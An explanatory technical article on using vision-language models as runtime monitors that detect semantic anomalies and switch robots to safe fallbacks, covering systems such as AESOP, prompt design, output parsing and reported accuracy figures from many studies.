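# Vision-language models as runtime monitors that trigger a robot's safe fallback

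## What these monitors are and what they are meant to catch

A runtime monitor checks whether a robot's usual controller should stay in control while the robot is running. Since about 2023, researchers have built such monitors from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text, and from related models with similarly broad training. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a safer behaviour, such as stopping, hovering or landing somewhere else. These monitors are mainly meant to catch dangers that the robot's sensors pick up but the rest of its software cannot interpret.

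Suppose a delivery drone is descending towards a landing pad covered in burning debris. Its position estimate is good, its path is clear, and its controller could land there. This controller is the nominal policy, which is usually learned and does the robot's task when nothing is wrong. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to motivate a complete system. An object detector first turns the camera image into short phrases about what is visible and where. A small language model then converts the phrases into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. The system compares this embedding with those stored from earlier, uneventful flights. Burning debris on a pad resembles nothing stored from those flights, so the system flags it.

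A larger language model then receives the description along with a list of possible responses. Meanwhile the drone keeps each of those responses within reach, generally by slowing down. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer. If the model classifies the oddity as harmless, the delivery continues. Otherwise the model selects a fallback, the safer behaviour that takes over after an alarm, which in the simulation meant landing in a parking lot or an open field. Each fallback ends in a recovery set, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely, such as hovering in a holding zone. For the trials on a real quadrotor, the team replaced the fire with a second drone parked on the target. The arriving drone diverted to another landing spot, and when drones occupied both spots, it went to the holding zone and hovered.

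In a growing number of robots, the nominal policy is itself a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a VLM and outputs motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model that combines the image with a written instruction, and a decoder that produces the robot's commands. A VLA has also had broad training, but it outputs movements rather than a judgment about whether the robot should continue.

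### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Engineers often call all such problems "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the data on which the system was trained or is known to work. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) noted in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of the term. They argued that roboticists should ask whether the whole robot still performs, not only whether one model's input looks unusual. This approach requires distinguishing at least four situations.

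Some unusual scenes are harmless. In the quadrotor trials, the embedding comparison flagged a keyboard on the ground, an object absent from the stored flights, and the language model correctly let the landing proceed. A monitor that treated everything new as dangerous would have aborted the delivery unnecessarily.

A semantic anomaly is an unusual situation that is dangerous because of what the scene means for the task, not because of geometry or sensor noise alone. The standard examples involve Tesla cars, and *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) is built around them. One car drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights that were not in service, and its display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Others braked for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. The object detectors were arguably right both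 times, since a traffic light on a truck is still a traffic light. The error was in going from "there is a stop sign" to "stop here". Elhafsi and colleagues define the term narrowly, as an odd combination of things that are each ordinary. Later authors use it for any situation that differs in meaning from a robot's past experience, which includes the burning pad.

A component fault is a failure in one part of the robot, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog, or a drone's vision model that was trained on daytime images but is used at night. These faults can occur in ordinary scenes. A common remedy is to check one sensor against another, which doesn't require understanding what the scene means.

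A task failure occurs when the robot does not do what it set out to do. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs (2026)* describes a robot that grasps a cup and drops it, after which a VLM recognises, with a slight delay, that the robot is back where it started, in front of the cup. Such failures can happen in familiar scenes, where a check for novelty has nothing to detect. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated tabletop tasks. It failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images.

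The distinctions matter because different detectors catch different things. Elhafsi and colleagues staged 50 semantic anomalies in a driving simulator and compared their monitor, a language model given text descriptions of the scene, with two conventional detectors. One measured the object detector's uncertainty, and the other how far an image departed from normal ones. Recall, the share of real hazards a monitor flags, was 92% for the language model, 30% for the uncertainty measure and 48% for the image measure. When the task was to catch ordinary mistakes by the object detector, the language model caught 9% and the uncertainty measure 80%.

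The first comparison makes the language model look somewhat better than it is. The model flagged 22% of harmless observations, against 7% for the uncertainty measure, and a single flag while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch. At two observations per second, 22% comes to about 26 false flags a minute. Other papers count false alarms per episode, which gives very different numbers for the same behaviour. Still, the reversal is hard to explain by thresholds alone, since the two had similar false-alarm rates on the second task. A robot needs both kinds of check if it is to be protected from both kinds of trouble.

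### Why ordinary safeguards miss semantic anomalies

A collision checker compares the space the robot is about to occupy with the space other things occupy, and lets the motion proceed if the two do not overlap. Because it uses only geometry, it can miss hazards that depend on what an object means or how a place is used. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diver-down flag, which means that people are in the water nearby. A vessel can steer around the flag and still pass over the divers. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a school playground is as flat at ten on a weekday morning as it is at midnight, but a drone could reasonably land there only at midnight.

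A classifier trained on known hazards can detect dangerous content in a scene, but only the kinds somebody thought to label. Its training may cover fire, people and vehicles parked on the pad, and the next incident may still involve something else. Combinations make this much worse, since 1,000 kinds of object form about 500,000 pairs, even before counting the ways each pair can be arranged. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a building site, where a person and a ladder are each unremarkable to a robot, but the robot could injure a person standing on a ladder. Better uncertainty estimates do not help either, because a perception model can be confident and correct that it sees a stop sign on the billboard.

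Broad pretraining might help because the internet contains knowledge that robot data lacks. For example, it has many examples of fires and explanations of why people keep away from them, while flight logs include few burning landing pads. People can tell traffic lights on a truck from traffic lights over a junction at a glance, and Elhafsi and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on a wide record of human experience could do the same without first seeing the robot fail.

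General knowledge about the world doesn't necessarily help predict when a particular robot will fail, though. In a second experiment, the same group placed distracting objects beside a simulated arm that was sorting blocks into bowls. Their language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to resemble the blocks or bowls and 16% of the neutral ones, which was fairly close to human judgement. It was much less useful for predicting when the arm would fail, because the arm's policy failed about 30% of the time even with no distractor present, often by reaching for empty parts of the table.

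### The parts of the system and how it fails

A complete system has five parts. The input is usually camera images, sometimes with speed and laser-range readings, though Mahato and Ren instead read the policy's internal activations. A detector turns the input into a score or a flag. A decision step determines whether the flag matters and which response fits. A switch then takes control away from the nominal policy. Such switches are much older than VLMs; in the Simplex architecture, for example, a simple verified controller takes over from a capable unverified one. Finally, the fallback moves the robot or holds it still. Many projects build only some of these parts. Ganai and colleagues assume that another monitor supplies the alarm and work on where the robot should go next, while the main analysis by Mahato and Ren ends with the score.

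The chain can fail in three ways: no alarm comes, the alarm comes late, or the fallback is itself unsafe.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) reports a striking case of missed alarms. The study gave three open VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters nearly 35,000 recorded frames from mobile robots and asked for one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Across 96 combinations of model, input and length of history, recall on the unsafe frames never exceeded 1.06%. The models did better on the potentially unsafe frames, where the best-scoring setup caught about half. The correct labels depended mainly on measured distance to the nearest person or obstacle, and the prompt didn't give the thresholds. The result is a good reason not to rely on a small VLM for close-range collision avoidance, but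 it has little bearing on burning pads.

For lateness, Farooq and colleagues supply a usable definition. A warning must arrive before the unsafe event by at least

reaction time + (speed ÷ braking deceleration) + safety margin.

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs three seconds' warning, with two seconds for braking and half a second each for reaction and margin. A correct warning two seconds before a collision is therefore too late to help much in avoiding it. Farooq and colleagues also set an upper limit on how early a warning can count, so that a model cannot earn credit by warning arbitrarily far in advance.

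The fallback itself can be unsafe, and this risk gets less attention than it should. In the driving simulations of Elhafsi and colleagues, the false stop signs and stray traffic lights were harmful because they made the car stop in the middle of intersections and on the freeway. Similarly, an emergency landing in a parking lot is unsafe if there are people in it. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use a VLM to choose emergency landing sites in a simulated city. Because people or traffic can move onto a site while the drone is on its way, their system queries the model again with a close-up view before the final descent. A model can also misjudge a site from the start. Hua and colleagues asked five recent VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vet candidate landing sites in overhead images. Of the sites the models approved, human annotators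 had marked between 3% and 25% unsuitable, depending on the model and the city.

False alarms are a safety concern as well as a waste of time, because each one starts an unnecessary fallback, with whatever risk that fallback carries. *RESCUE (2026)*, a study of monitors for VLAs across 1,562 episodes, compared outcomes with and without the intervention that an alarm triggers. Some monitors that scored best on conventional detection and timing measures still did net harm once the effects of false alarms and interventions were included.

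### Where they have been tried

Most of the evidence comes from research trials, which vary widely in how much of a real robot they involve. Drone trials have gone furthest, running the full chain on quadrotors in small test areas. The road-vehicle monitors discussed above ran in simulation. For vessels, Christensen and colleagues used 40 recorded harbour scenes, then a live harbour run that went from an alert to a cautious manoeuvre to an operator taking over by joystick. For legged robots, Ganai and colleagues classified hazards in data that a four-legged ANYmal recorded in a room under construction, which tests the classification but not the robot's response. *Harness Robotic OS (2026)* also puts a VLM on a four-legged robot, but the model looks for hazards in the property under inspection, such as a blocked fire passage, and separate software handles the robot's own safety. Much of the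 work on manipulators has used simulated arms.

Most deployed robots are of a different kind. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) observes that most are still industrial machines, around 5 million of them, that each repeat one task. Four-legged inspection robots are in early production, and household humanoids are prototypes.

The closest thing to a deployed semantic monitor is in self-driving taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a VLM, fine-tuned on the company's driving data, that can prompt the car to turn around or take another route when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lane is clear. This signal is an input to the driving system rather than a separate monitor with the authority to take control away from it. Waymo gives no figures for how often the signal is right.

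## What the model is shown and how it is asked

A monitor's answer depends heavily on how the scene is presented to the model. Early systems gave the model a written list of objects. Later ones provide images, short video clips, sensor readings or records of earlier failures. Each form omits some information, which the model can only infer.

### A written list of objects

The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built in 2023 used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that accepted only text, so an object detector called OWL-ViT first described the camera image in words. Twice a second, it searched the image for phrases from a vocabulary the team had written, which paired objects with places such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The phrases it found went into a fixed prompt, which included a worked example in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's bright green balloon for a green light.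 The language model then answered four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. After that, the model labelled the whole scene normal or anomalous.

The monitor's overall recall was 92%. It caught every out-of-place object, such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane, and 94% of the stop signs on billboards, but only 84% of the traffic lights on trucks. It did worst with ordinary traffic lights, flagging 46% of observations in drives that contained a working light and nothing unusual.

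The detector caused much of this. It sometimes reported objects that were not there, and it described at least one real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. Replacing its output with correct descriptions from the simulator raised recall to 100% and reduced false flags from 22% to 8% of harmless observations. A detector can also miss an object, such as a puddle, and the language model then can't take it into account because it receives only the detector's list.

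Even an accurate list of objects loses detail. The language model interpreted "house on the sidewalk" as a house blocking the pavement. In the block-sorting test, it answered that a light brown fedora could not be mistaken for an orange bowl because the colour names differed, although the two looked alike. In two of the driving errors, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the model's answer. Its explanations often followed the worked example closely, so the team left examples out of the block-sorting prompt.

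That second test had 250 episodes with no extra object, 250 with a neutral one and 250 with one that resembled the blocks or bowls. The descriptions came straight from the simulator, so detector errors could not affect the results. For comparison, the team also tested an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. It flagged 51% of the lookalikes, while the language model flagged 86%. But when a lookalike was present, the language model flagged 83% of the episodes in which the arm failed and 90% of those in which it succeeded, so its flag did not help distinguish failures from successes. The team had prompted it to flag any similarity "just in case".

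### Single images and video

A VLM that receives the image itself isn't limited to someone else's description of the scene, and it can see that a traffic light is on a truck. But a single image doesn't show what happened earlier. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a small test with 20 images of a robot arm at a tap. In half of them, the arm was in nearly the right pose but had not touched the tap. The VLM judged success much more accurately when it also received one image from the start of a correct run and one from the end. VLMs can also miss small details. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested VLMs on 2,197 recorded manipulation attempts and found that cropping the image to the part that decided the outcome made the best detector 2.4 percentage points more accurate. For a safety monitor, however, the crop may leave out the hazard.

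Video adds movement, but most VLMs receive it as a sample of still frames. *RoboGrade* (2026), a study of how well VLMs grade robot performance, notes that Google's interface for Gemini 3.8 Flash samples one frame per second. At that rate, a bottle can slip from a gripper and hit the floor between two frames.

Showing the model more frames per second helps only up to a point. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 simulated or generated videos of household robots doing something dangerous for *HomeSafe-Bench*. They tested their own monitor at 1, 2, 5 and 10 frames per second, using a score out of 100 that rewards timely warnings. It scored 23.5 at one frame per second, 25.0 at five and 24.9 at ten. The differences are small, and all the scores are low. In their main tests of other models, they printed the time in the corner of every frame, because VLMs read a printed time more reliably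 than they judge when something happened.

At any frame rate, the model cannot use anything that happened before the first frame it receives. The reasoning model in the same monitor received only the last few frames, and it missed one hazard because the important cue had appeared earlier. One remedy is to choose frames by event instead of at fixed intervals. *LabRobFail* (2026), which studies robots in chemistry laboratories, picks frames at the points where the robot changes action and arranges them in a grid, with a row for each time and a column for each camera view. This covers a long task with few frames. It suits diagnosing failures afterwards better than monitoring, because an accident can happen between changes of action.

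### Images with speed and distance readings

A camera image is a poor guide to the robot's speed or its distance from an obstacle. Designers can add both as text, taking speed from odometry, which estimates the robot's motion, and distance from LiDAR, which measures it with a laser. To test whether this helps, Farooq and colleagues used 25 recordings from three sources: HuRoN, in which a robot drives indoors among people; runs by TIAGo, an indoor robot from PAL Robotics; and CrowdBot, in which a robot moves through outdoor crowds. Of the 34,912 frames, 24,996 were safe, 8,497 potentially unsafe and 1,419 unsafe. A TIAGo frame counted as unsafe if the nearest obstacle ahead was closer than 0.35 metres, and as potentially unsafe if it was between 0.35 and 0.80 metres away.

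The three VLMs were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. Each received between 2 and 32 consecutive frames, in steps of two, giving 16 history lengths. Each ran once with images alone and once with readings added, including obstacle distance and stopping estimates. The prompt was otherwise the same for all three.

Qwen was the best classifier, labelling between 71.7% and 73.4% of frames correctly from images alone, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. Macro-F1 is more informative because it averages the scores for the three classes, so the rare unsafe frames count as much as the common safe ones. Each class's score reflects both missed frames and wrongly assigned ones. Qwen achieved the best macro-F1, 44.9%, with 32 frames and the added readings. Always answering "safe" would score about 28%.

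The readings mainly helped Qwen with the middle class, potentially unsafe scenes, where its recall at 32 frames rose from 31% to 50%. Its recall on unsafe scenes stayed near zero. This is strange, because about two thirds of the unsafe frames came from TIAGo, and a few lines of ordinary code could reproduce TIAGo's labels exactly from its laser scan.

Longer histories did not reliably help either. Qwen was somewhat more accurate with the longest ones when it also had the readings. InternVL, given only images, was right on 66% of frames with a history of 2 and 54% with a history of 32.

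A monitor might also use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen label. This is useful only if wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence. For Qwen they did at every history length, although the correlation between confidence and correctness was modest, at 0.29 to 0.35 with images alone. Qwen's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than any other model's did across the study. For InternVL with 26 or more images and no readings, the correlation was about −0.5, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong, and a rule that trusted only its confident answers would have lowered accuracy.

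To test early warning, Farooq and colleagues counted any answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and compared the timing of these warnings with that of 86 unsafe events. In the table, a warning is actionable if it came in time to brake and no more than five seconds earlier than necessary, the most generous limit they tried.

| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
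| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 images and readings | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

With six images, InternVL labelled only 54% of frames correctly but gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, probably because it labelled many more scenes potentially unsafe. Most frames were safe, so this lowered its accuracy, but it also made it more likely that a warning had already been given when an event occurred. The warnings before 84 events are therefore weak evidence that InternVL predicted any of them. The counts of actionable warnings are a better guide, but they are too close together to rank the models with much confidence.

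### Examples of past failures

The model can also receive records of past failures. *Fail-RAG* (Salvi and Hu, 2026) uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant records and adds them to the prompt. The system joins a series of camera frames into one image. CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for images and text, converts this image into an embedding of 512 numbers. The system then finds the stored failures with the most similar embeddings and gives them, along with the current image, to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. An engineer can cover a new kind of failure by adding examples to the store, without retraining the VLM.

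In five warehouse tasks, some simulated and some on real arms, the model had to say which parts of the operation, such as the arm or the pallet, were normal and which were not. Retrieval raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. It did not raise accuracy in one setting of a task in which a mobile robot carried a stack of goods, and CLIP often retrieved the wrong records for that task. Retrieval generally helped more where the stored failures had clearly different embeddings, which a team could check before relying on the method.

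The test images showed the same kinds of failure as the stored ones, so the gain is in recognising known failures and is little evidence of how the method would handle a hazard that nobody has recorded. A misleading match might even lead the model to the wrong explanation. The method is also slow to react, because the joined image isn't complete until its last frame arrives. The frame counts and sampling rates imply that one image covers about ten seconds of the transport task and around a minute and a half of stacking boxes on a pallet.

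### Wording the question

Whether a scene is dangerous depends on what the robot is about to do, so the prompt should name the task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of scenes that differed mainly in whether the action was safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. From the image alone, Qwen3-VL-32B caught 24% of the unsafe cases. When it also received the instruction and the planned type of action, it caught 83%, while false alarms on safe scenes rose only from 13% to 14%. From text alone it caught 92% but flagged 25% of the safe scenes. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, called every scene unsafe when it had only the image. This test favours text because the instruction usually revealed the danger, whereas an instruction to land on a pad would not reveal that the pad is on fire.

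The prompt must also make clear what counts as a hazard. Chen and colleagues asked whether the next step "could cause harm", and Qwen3-VL-32B missed every case of property damage or loss. It let the robot throw away valuables, scoring the risk at 0.10 out of 1. Presumably it took "harm" to mean injury, and a prompt that mentioned loss and damage might have done better. *WAtcher* (2026) uses a much narrower prompt, which defines a hazard as an unintended collision. The model estimates the probability of one within 0.96 seconds. It also receives the robot's state and candidate commands, with an explanation of what each number means. The definition suits collision prediction, but a model that followed it strictly would ignore a chemical spill.

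Some designers write the rules themselves. For example, a prompt by Pu and colleagues states that heating a sealed container is dangerous. In one of their reported successes, their monitor stopped a robot that was putting a sealed plastic container into a microwave, while GPT-5.1, whose prompt lacked that rule, judged the action safe. This shows that a written rule can work, but it is poor evidence of whether the monitor would catch hazards the prompt doesn't mention.

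The prompt should also describe what the robot can do. A shallow puddle matters more to a small wheeled robot than to a drone, and the model cannot always tell from a forward-facing camera which one it is monitoring. In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues listed their monitor's lack of direct information about the car's capabilities as a weakness.

Designers also choose whether to ask the model for a label alone or for reasoning first. A label alone is quicker to generate and simpler to process. But a language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Pu and colleagues ask for the reasoning first, while Chen and colleagues ask for the decision and then a brief reason.

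A VLM can also be trained for the task. *Guardian* (2025) trains one on step-by-step reasoning that a larger model wrote, while *I-FailSense* (2025) adds a separate classifier to the VLM, on the grounds that a good explanation and an accurate alarm are different goals. Neither approach is certain to help, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the pretrained models they started from.

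Most of these systems ask for the answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. In *KITE* (2026), the VLM lists up to three frames in which a failure may have occurred, each with a confidence value, and a simple program picks the top one. A fixed format also lets the designer decide what the model may do when it is unsure. Salvi and Hu allow "normal", "anomalous" or "unknown" for each part of the operation, and report that limiting the model to these three improved accuracy. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety test for VLMs in general, requires a decision every time and records ambiguous evidence in a separate field. Either design can work on a robot if the control program has a specific rule for when the model is unsure, because without one the robot will probably continue its task.

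Models also return answers that a program cannot parse. Pu and colleagues treat these as a separate type of error, which includes missing verdicts and impossible times. If the program ignores these answers, the monitor will not raise an alarm when unusual images cause the model to give them, which is when the monitor is needed. Treating every unparseable answer as a full alarm would cause 72 alarms an hour at two queries per second, even if only 1% of answers were unparseable.

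A reasonable compromise is for the robot to treat an unreadable answer as "unknown", slow down and ask again with a new image. Repeating the same request is less useful, because many monitors run the model with its randomness turned off and would probably get the same text back. If the second answer is also unreadable, the robot should start its fallback. The program must not reuse its last readable answer, because an old "continue" would then stay in effect.

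### A leaking bottle in a warehouse

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying cartons down an aisle, and a bottle of cleaning fluid has fallen from a shelf and started to leak. A prompt for its monitor might read:

> You monitor a wheeled warehouse robot carrying cartons at 1 metre per second. It can slow down, stop or take another aisle. It cannot clean the floor or move objects. Its plan is to drive straight ahead for 5 metres. The images show the last 2 seconds, oldest first. A hazard is anything that could injure a person, damage goods, spread a spill or make the wheels slip. Return only one JSON object, with these fields in this order: "observation" (one sentence about the floor and the path), "path_clear" ("yes", "no" or "unclear") and "status" ("continue", "hazard" or "unknown"). Use "unknown" if the images do not show enough to decide.

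The observation comes first so that the model describes the floor before it decides. The "path_clear" field deliberately overlaps with "status" so that the program can catch some contradictions between them.

| Possible output | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| `{"observation": "Liquid from a fallen bottle covers the aisle ahead.", "path_clear": "no", "status": "hazard"}` | Raise the alarm and start the fallback. |
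| `{"observation": "A bottle stands on a shelf and the floor is dry.", "path_clear": "yes", "status": "continue"}` | Carry on until the next check. |
| `{"observation": "The floor near a bottle is shiny, perhaps wet.", "path_clear": "unclear", "status": "unknown"}` | Slow down and send new images. Stop if the answer is still "unknown" when the robot reaches its last safe braking point. |
| `{"observation": "Liquid is spreading across the aisle.", "path_clear": "no", "status": "continue"}` | Treat the contradiction as "unknown". |
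| `{"observation": "A bottle lies on its side.", "path_clear": "no", "status": "caution"}` | Treat the answer as unreadable, because "caution" is not an allowed value. |
| `There is a bottle on the floor, but I see no immediate hazard.` | Treat the answer as unreadable. Do not search it for the word "hazard", which also appears in "no immediate hazard". |
| `{"observation": "A bottle lies on its` | Treat the answer as unreadable, because it stops partway through. |

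The program cannot detect a well-formed answer that is wrong. If the model overlooks the liquid and returns "The floor is dry", "yes" and "continue", every field is valid and the robot drives into the spill.

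## A fast similarity check that wakes a slower reasoning model

Most images from a working robot show nothing unusual, so sending every one to a large model would waste time and money. Sinha and colleagues therefore gave AESOP, their 2024 drone system from the burning-pad example, a fast detector that uses little compute and checks for unfamiliar scenes at nearly every control step. The system calls its slow reasoner, a larger generative model, only when the detector flags a scene. The reasoner then assesses the danger and may choose a response.

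### Scoring a scene by its closest match

The fast detector needs a record of normal operation but no examples of hazards. Each stored observation is a short text that states what the robot is, what it is doing and which objects are in view. An embedding model processes these texts before the robot starts work. The team found that embedding an object's name alone did not capture how the object related to the robot and to other things in the scene.

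When the robot is running, the same model embeds the current description. Call the result e, and call the stored embeddings e₁ to e_N. The detector measures how similar e is to each stored embedding by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(e, eᵢ) = (e · eᵢ) ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖eᵢ‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom divides by their lengths. The answer is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The anomaly score is the best match with its sign reversed:

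s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ), taken over all stored embeddings

A score close to −1 means that the robot has met something very similar before, and a higher score means a stranger scene.

The threshold also comes from the stored observations. The detector scores each one against only the others, because an observation would match itself perfectly and score −1. The threshold τ is the α-quantile of these N scores, the smallest value at least as high as a fraction α of them. The detector flags any scene that scores above τ. With α at 0.95, it should flag about 5% of normal scenes, provided that future normal scenes resemble the stored ones. At ten checks a second, that averages one flag every two seconds, although the flags would tend to bunch together because consecutive images are alike.

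A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers instead of several hundred, so that each scene is an arrow on a flat page. The drone has four stored scenes:

| Stored scene | Direction | Closest other scene | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty landing pad | 0° | Leaves, 10° away | −0.985 |
| Leaves on the pad | 10° | Empty pad, 10° away | −0.985 |
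| Car parked beside the pad | 25° | Leaves, 15° away | −0.966 |
| Bicycle lying near the pad | 45° | Car, 20° away | −0.940 |

Since 0.95 × 4 is 3.8, the threshold must be at least as high as all four scores, so it equals the highest, −0.940. The check flags any new scene that is more than 20° from every stored one.

| New scene | Direction | Closest stored scene | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
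| Burning debris on the pad | 80° | Bicycle, 35° away | −0.819 | Flag |
| Keyboard near the pad | 70° | Bicycle, 25° away | −0.906 | Flag |
| Thin cable across the pad | 30° | Car, 5° away | −0.996 | No flag |

The slow reasoner can dismiss the keyboard and respond to the fire. But it never receives the observation of the cable, which could catch a rotor, so the drone continues landing.

Sinha and colleagues generally scored a scene by its five closest matches instead of one, which works better when few observations are available. For the real drone, they used only the closest match and chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a second set of observations, collected with unfamiliar objects and obstructed landing spots. This gives more control over missed hazards but, unlike the quantile method, requires examples of anomalies.

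### How well it worked in 2024

The first tests used written descriptions of scenes, so errors in reading images could not affect the results. They covered 1,551 scenarios for a warehouse robot sorting objects on a conveyor belt, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi that takes off vertically. The anomalies included a leaking bleach bottle on the belt, a blank speed-limit sign and a rooftop landing site on fire.

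On the air-taxi scenarios, the hardest of the three, a detector built on MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, classified 93% correctly. A 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral reached 94%. GPT-4 scored 75% when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned step by step. But the small model had a large advantage because it could compare each scene with a store that covered nearly every normal object and combination, while GPT-4 received only a description of the aircraft and its job. The result shows the value of knowing what is normal for a particular robot, but it is weaker evidence of how the models compare in general.

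The detector's accuracy depended more on which normal scenarios were stored than on how many. Adding scenarios at random improved accuracy only up to a point, but accuracy kept rising steadily as the store covered a larger share of normal "concepts", which are objects or combinations such as "icy helipad". With poor coverage, the detector could treat a swarming flock of birds as normal because it resembled the single flying bird in its records. Storing other normal flying objects, such as blimps, helped it tell the two apart, perhaps because broader coverage allows a tighter threshold.

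The method was less reliable on images. The team reused the driving simulations of Elhafsi and colleagues and had an object detector describe each image. The best accuracy with these descriptions was about 70%. Correcting the descriptions raised it to 94%, using Mistral. MPNet did much worse here, catching 69% of the anomalies against Mistral's 95%, and its accuracy generally fell as the number of objects in the scene grew. The written scenes had contained at most three objects.

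### Why novelty and danger need separate tests

Similarity to past experience does not indicate whether something new is dangerous. An air taxi may have no record of either another plane on a known flight path or a fighter jet, but only the fighter jet is a reason to divert. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the slow reasoner could make this distinction. They gave it only anomalies, some dangerous and some harmless, and asked whether the aircraft should continue or start a fallback.

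| Model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies that triggered a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

Model size mattered much more in this stage than in the first. Llama 2 did little better than guessing, although its embeddings had worked well for detecting novelty. Reasoning step by step made GPT-4 much better at catching dangers but also led to a few more false alarms.

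The two stages multiply each other's results:

recall of the system = share of hazards flagged × share of flagged hazards judged dangerous

If the fast detector flagged 90% of hazards and the slow reasoner then recognised 89% of those, the system would catch about 80%. The main attraction of the design is that the second check reduces false alarms. If the detector flags 5% of normal scenes and the slow reasoner wrongly confirms one in ten of those, only 0.5% of normal scenes lead to a fallback. But a better slow reasoner can't raise recall above 90%, because the detector doesn't pass it the remaining hazards.

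This limit can be severe for hazards made of familiar parts. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, applied the closest-match idea directly to images from the same driving simulations. They used DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without text, to embed 256 small patches of each image. This version flagged 4% of the frames with a stop sign on a billboard, since both stop signs and billboards appeared in the normal drives. A second version averaged the patches belonging to each object and ignored small isolated flags, which raised the figure to 17%. Even a perfect slow reasoner behind that detector would miss 83% of those frames. (The 94% that Elhafsi and colleagues reported for billboard stop signs is not comparable, because it does not count individual frames.)

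Both versions did better with traffic lights on a truck, succeeding on 37% and 54% of frames, but not always for the right reason. In one case, the patch version flagged the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck that was missing from the stored drives, but not the lights it carried.

Calling the slow reasoner at regular intervals, even without a flag, helps only if the model recognises the hazard, and GPT-4o caught just 12% of the stop-sign frames in the same test. Another option is to run a VLM alongside the fast detector and have them check for different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot arm that uses both. The fast detector checks whether the policy's successive plans agree with each other, which caught 99% of erratic failures in one task, while the VLM checks for cases where the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress.

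A designer can store dangers as well as normal scenes. In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), the fast detector compares image features with a library of things that have already caused the robot trouble, and a VLM works out the cause of each new disturbance afterwards. Ganai and colleagues' system compares scenes with named failure modes instead. Either approach could catch a hazard that looks like one already recorded or named, but neither can flag something merely because it is new.

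Sinha and colleagues also suggest learning from the slow reasoner's verdicts, so that the fast check would not flag a harmless keyboard twice. This would avoid many calls to the slow reasoner, but any hazard the slow reasoner mistakenly dismissed would count as normal from then on.

### Fast detectors that do not use language

Converting an image into text before embedding it adds a step that can fail, so many newer detectors work directly from images or motion. But in AESOP's tests, using images led to more false alarms on unfamiliar roads than using text. With CLIP image embeddings, the detector caught 86% of the driving anomalies and flagged 5% of normal observations. When the team removed the routes with anomalies from the stored drives, so that the car was on unfamiliar roads, false alarms rose to 57% because the detector was reacting to new scenery. With the text-based version using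 Mistral, they rose from 5% to 19%.

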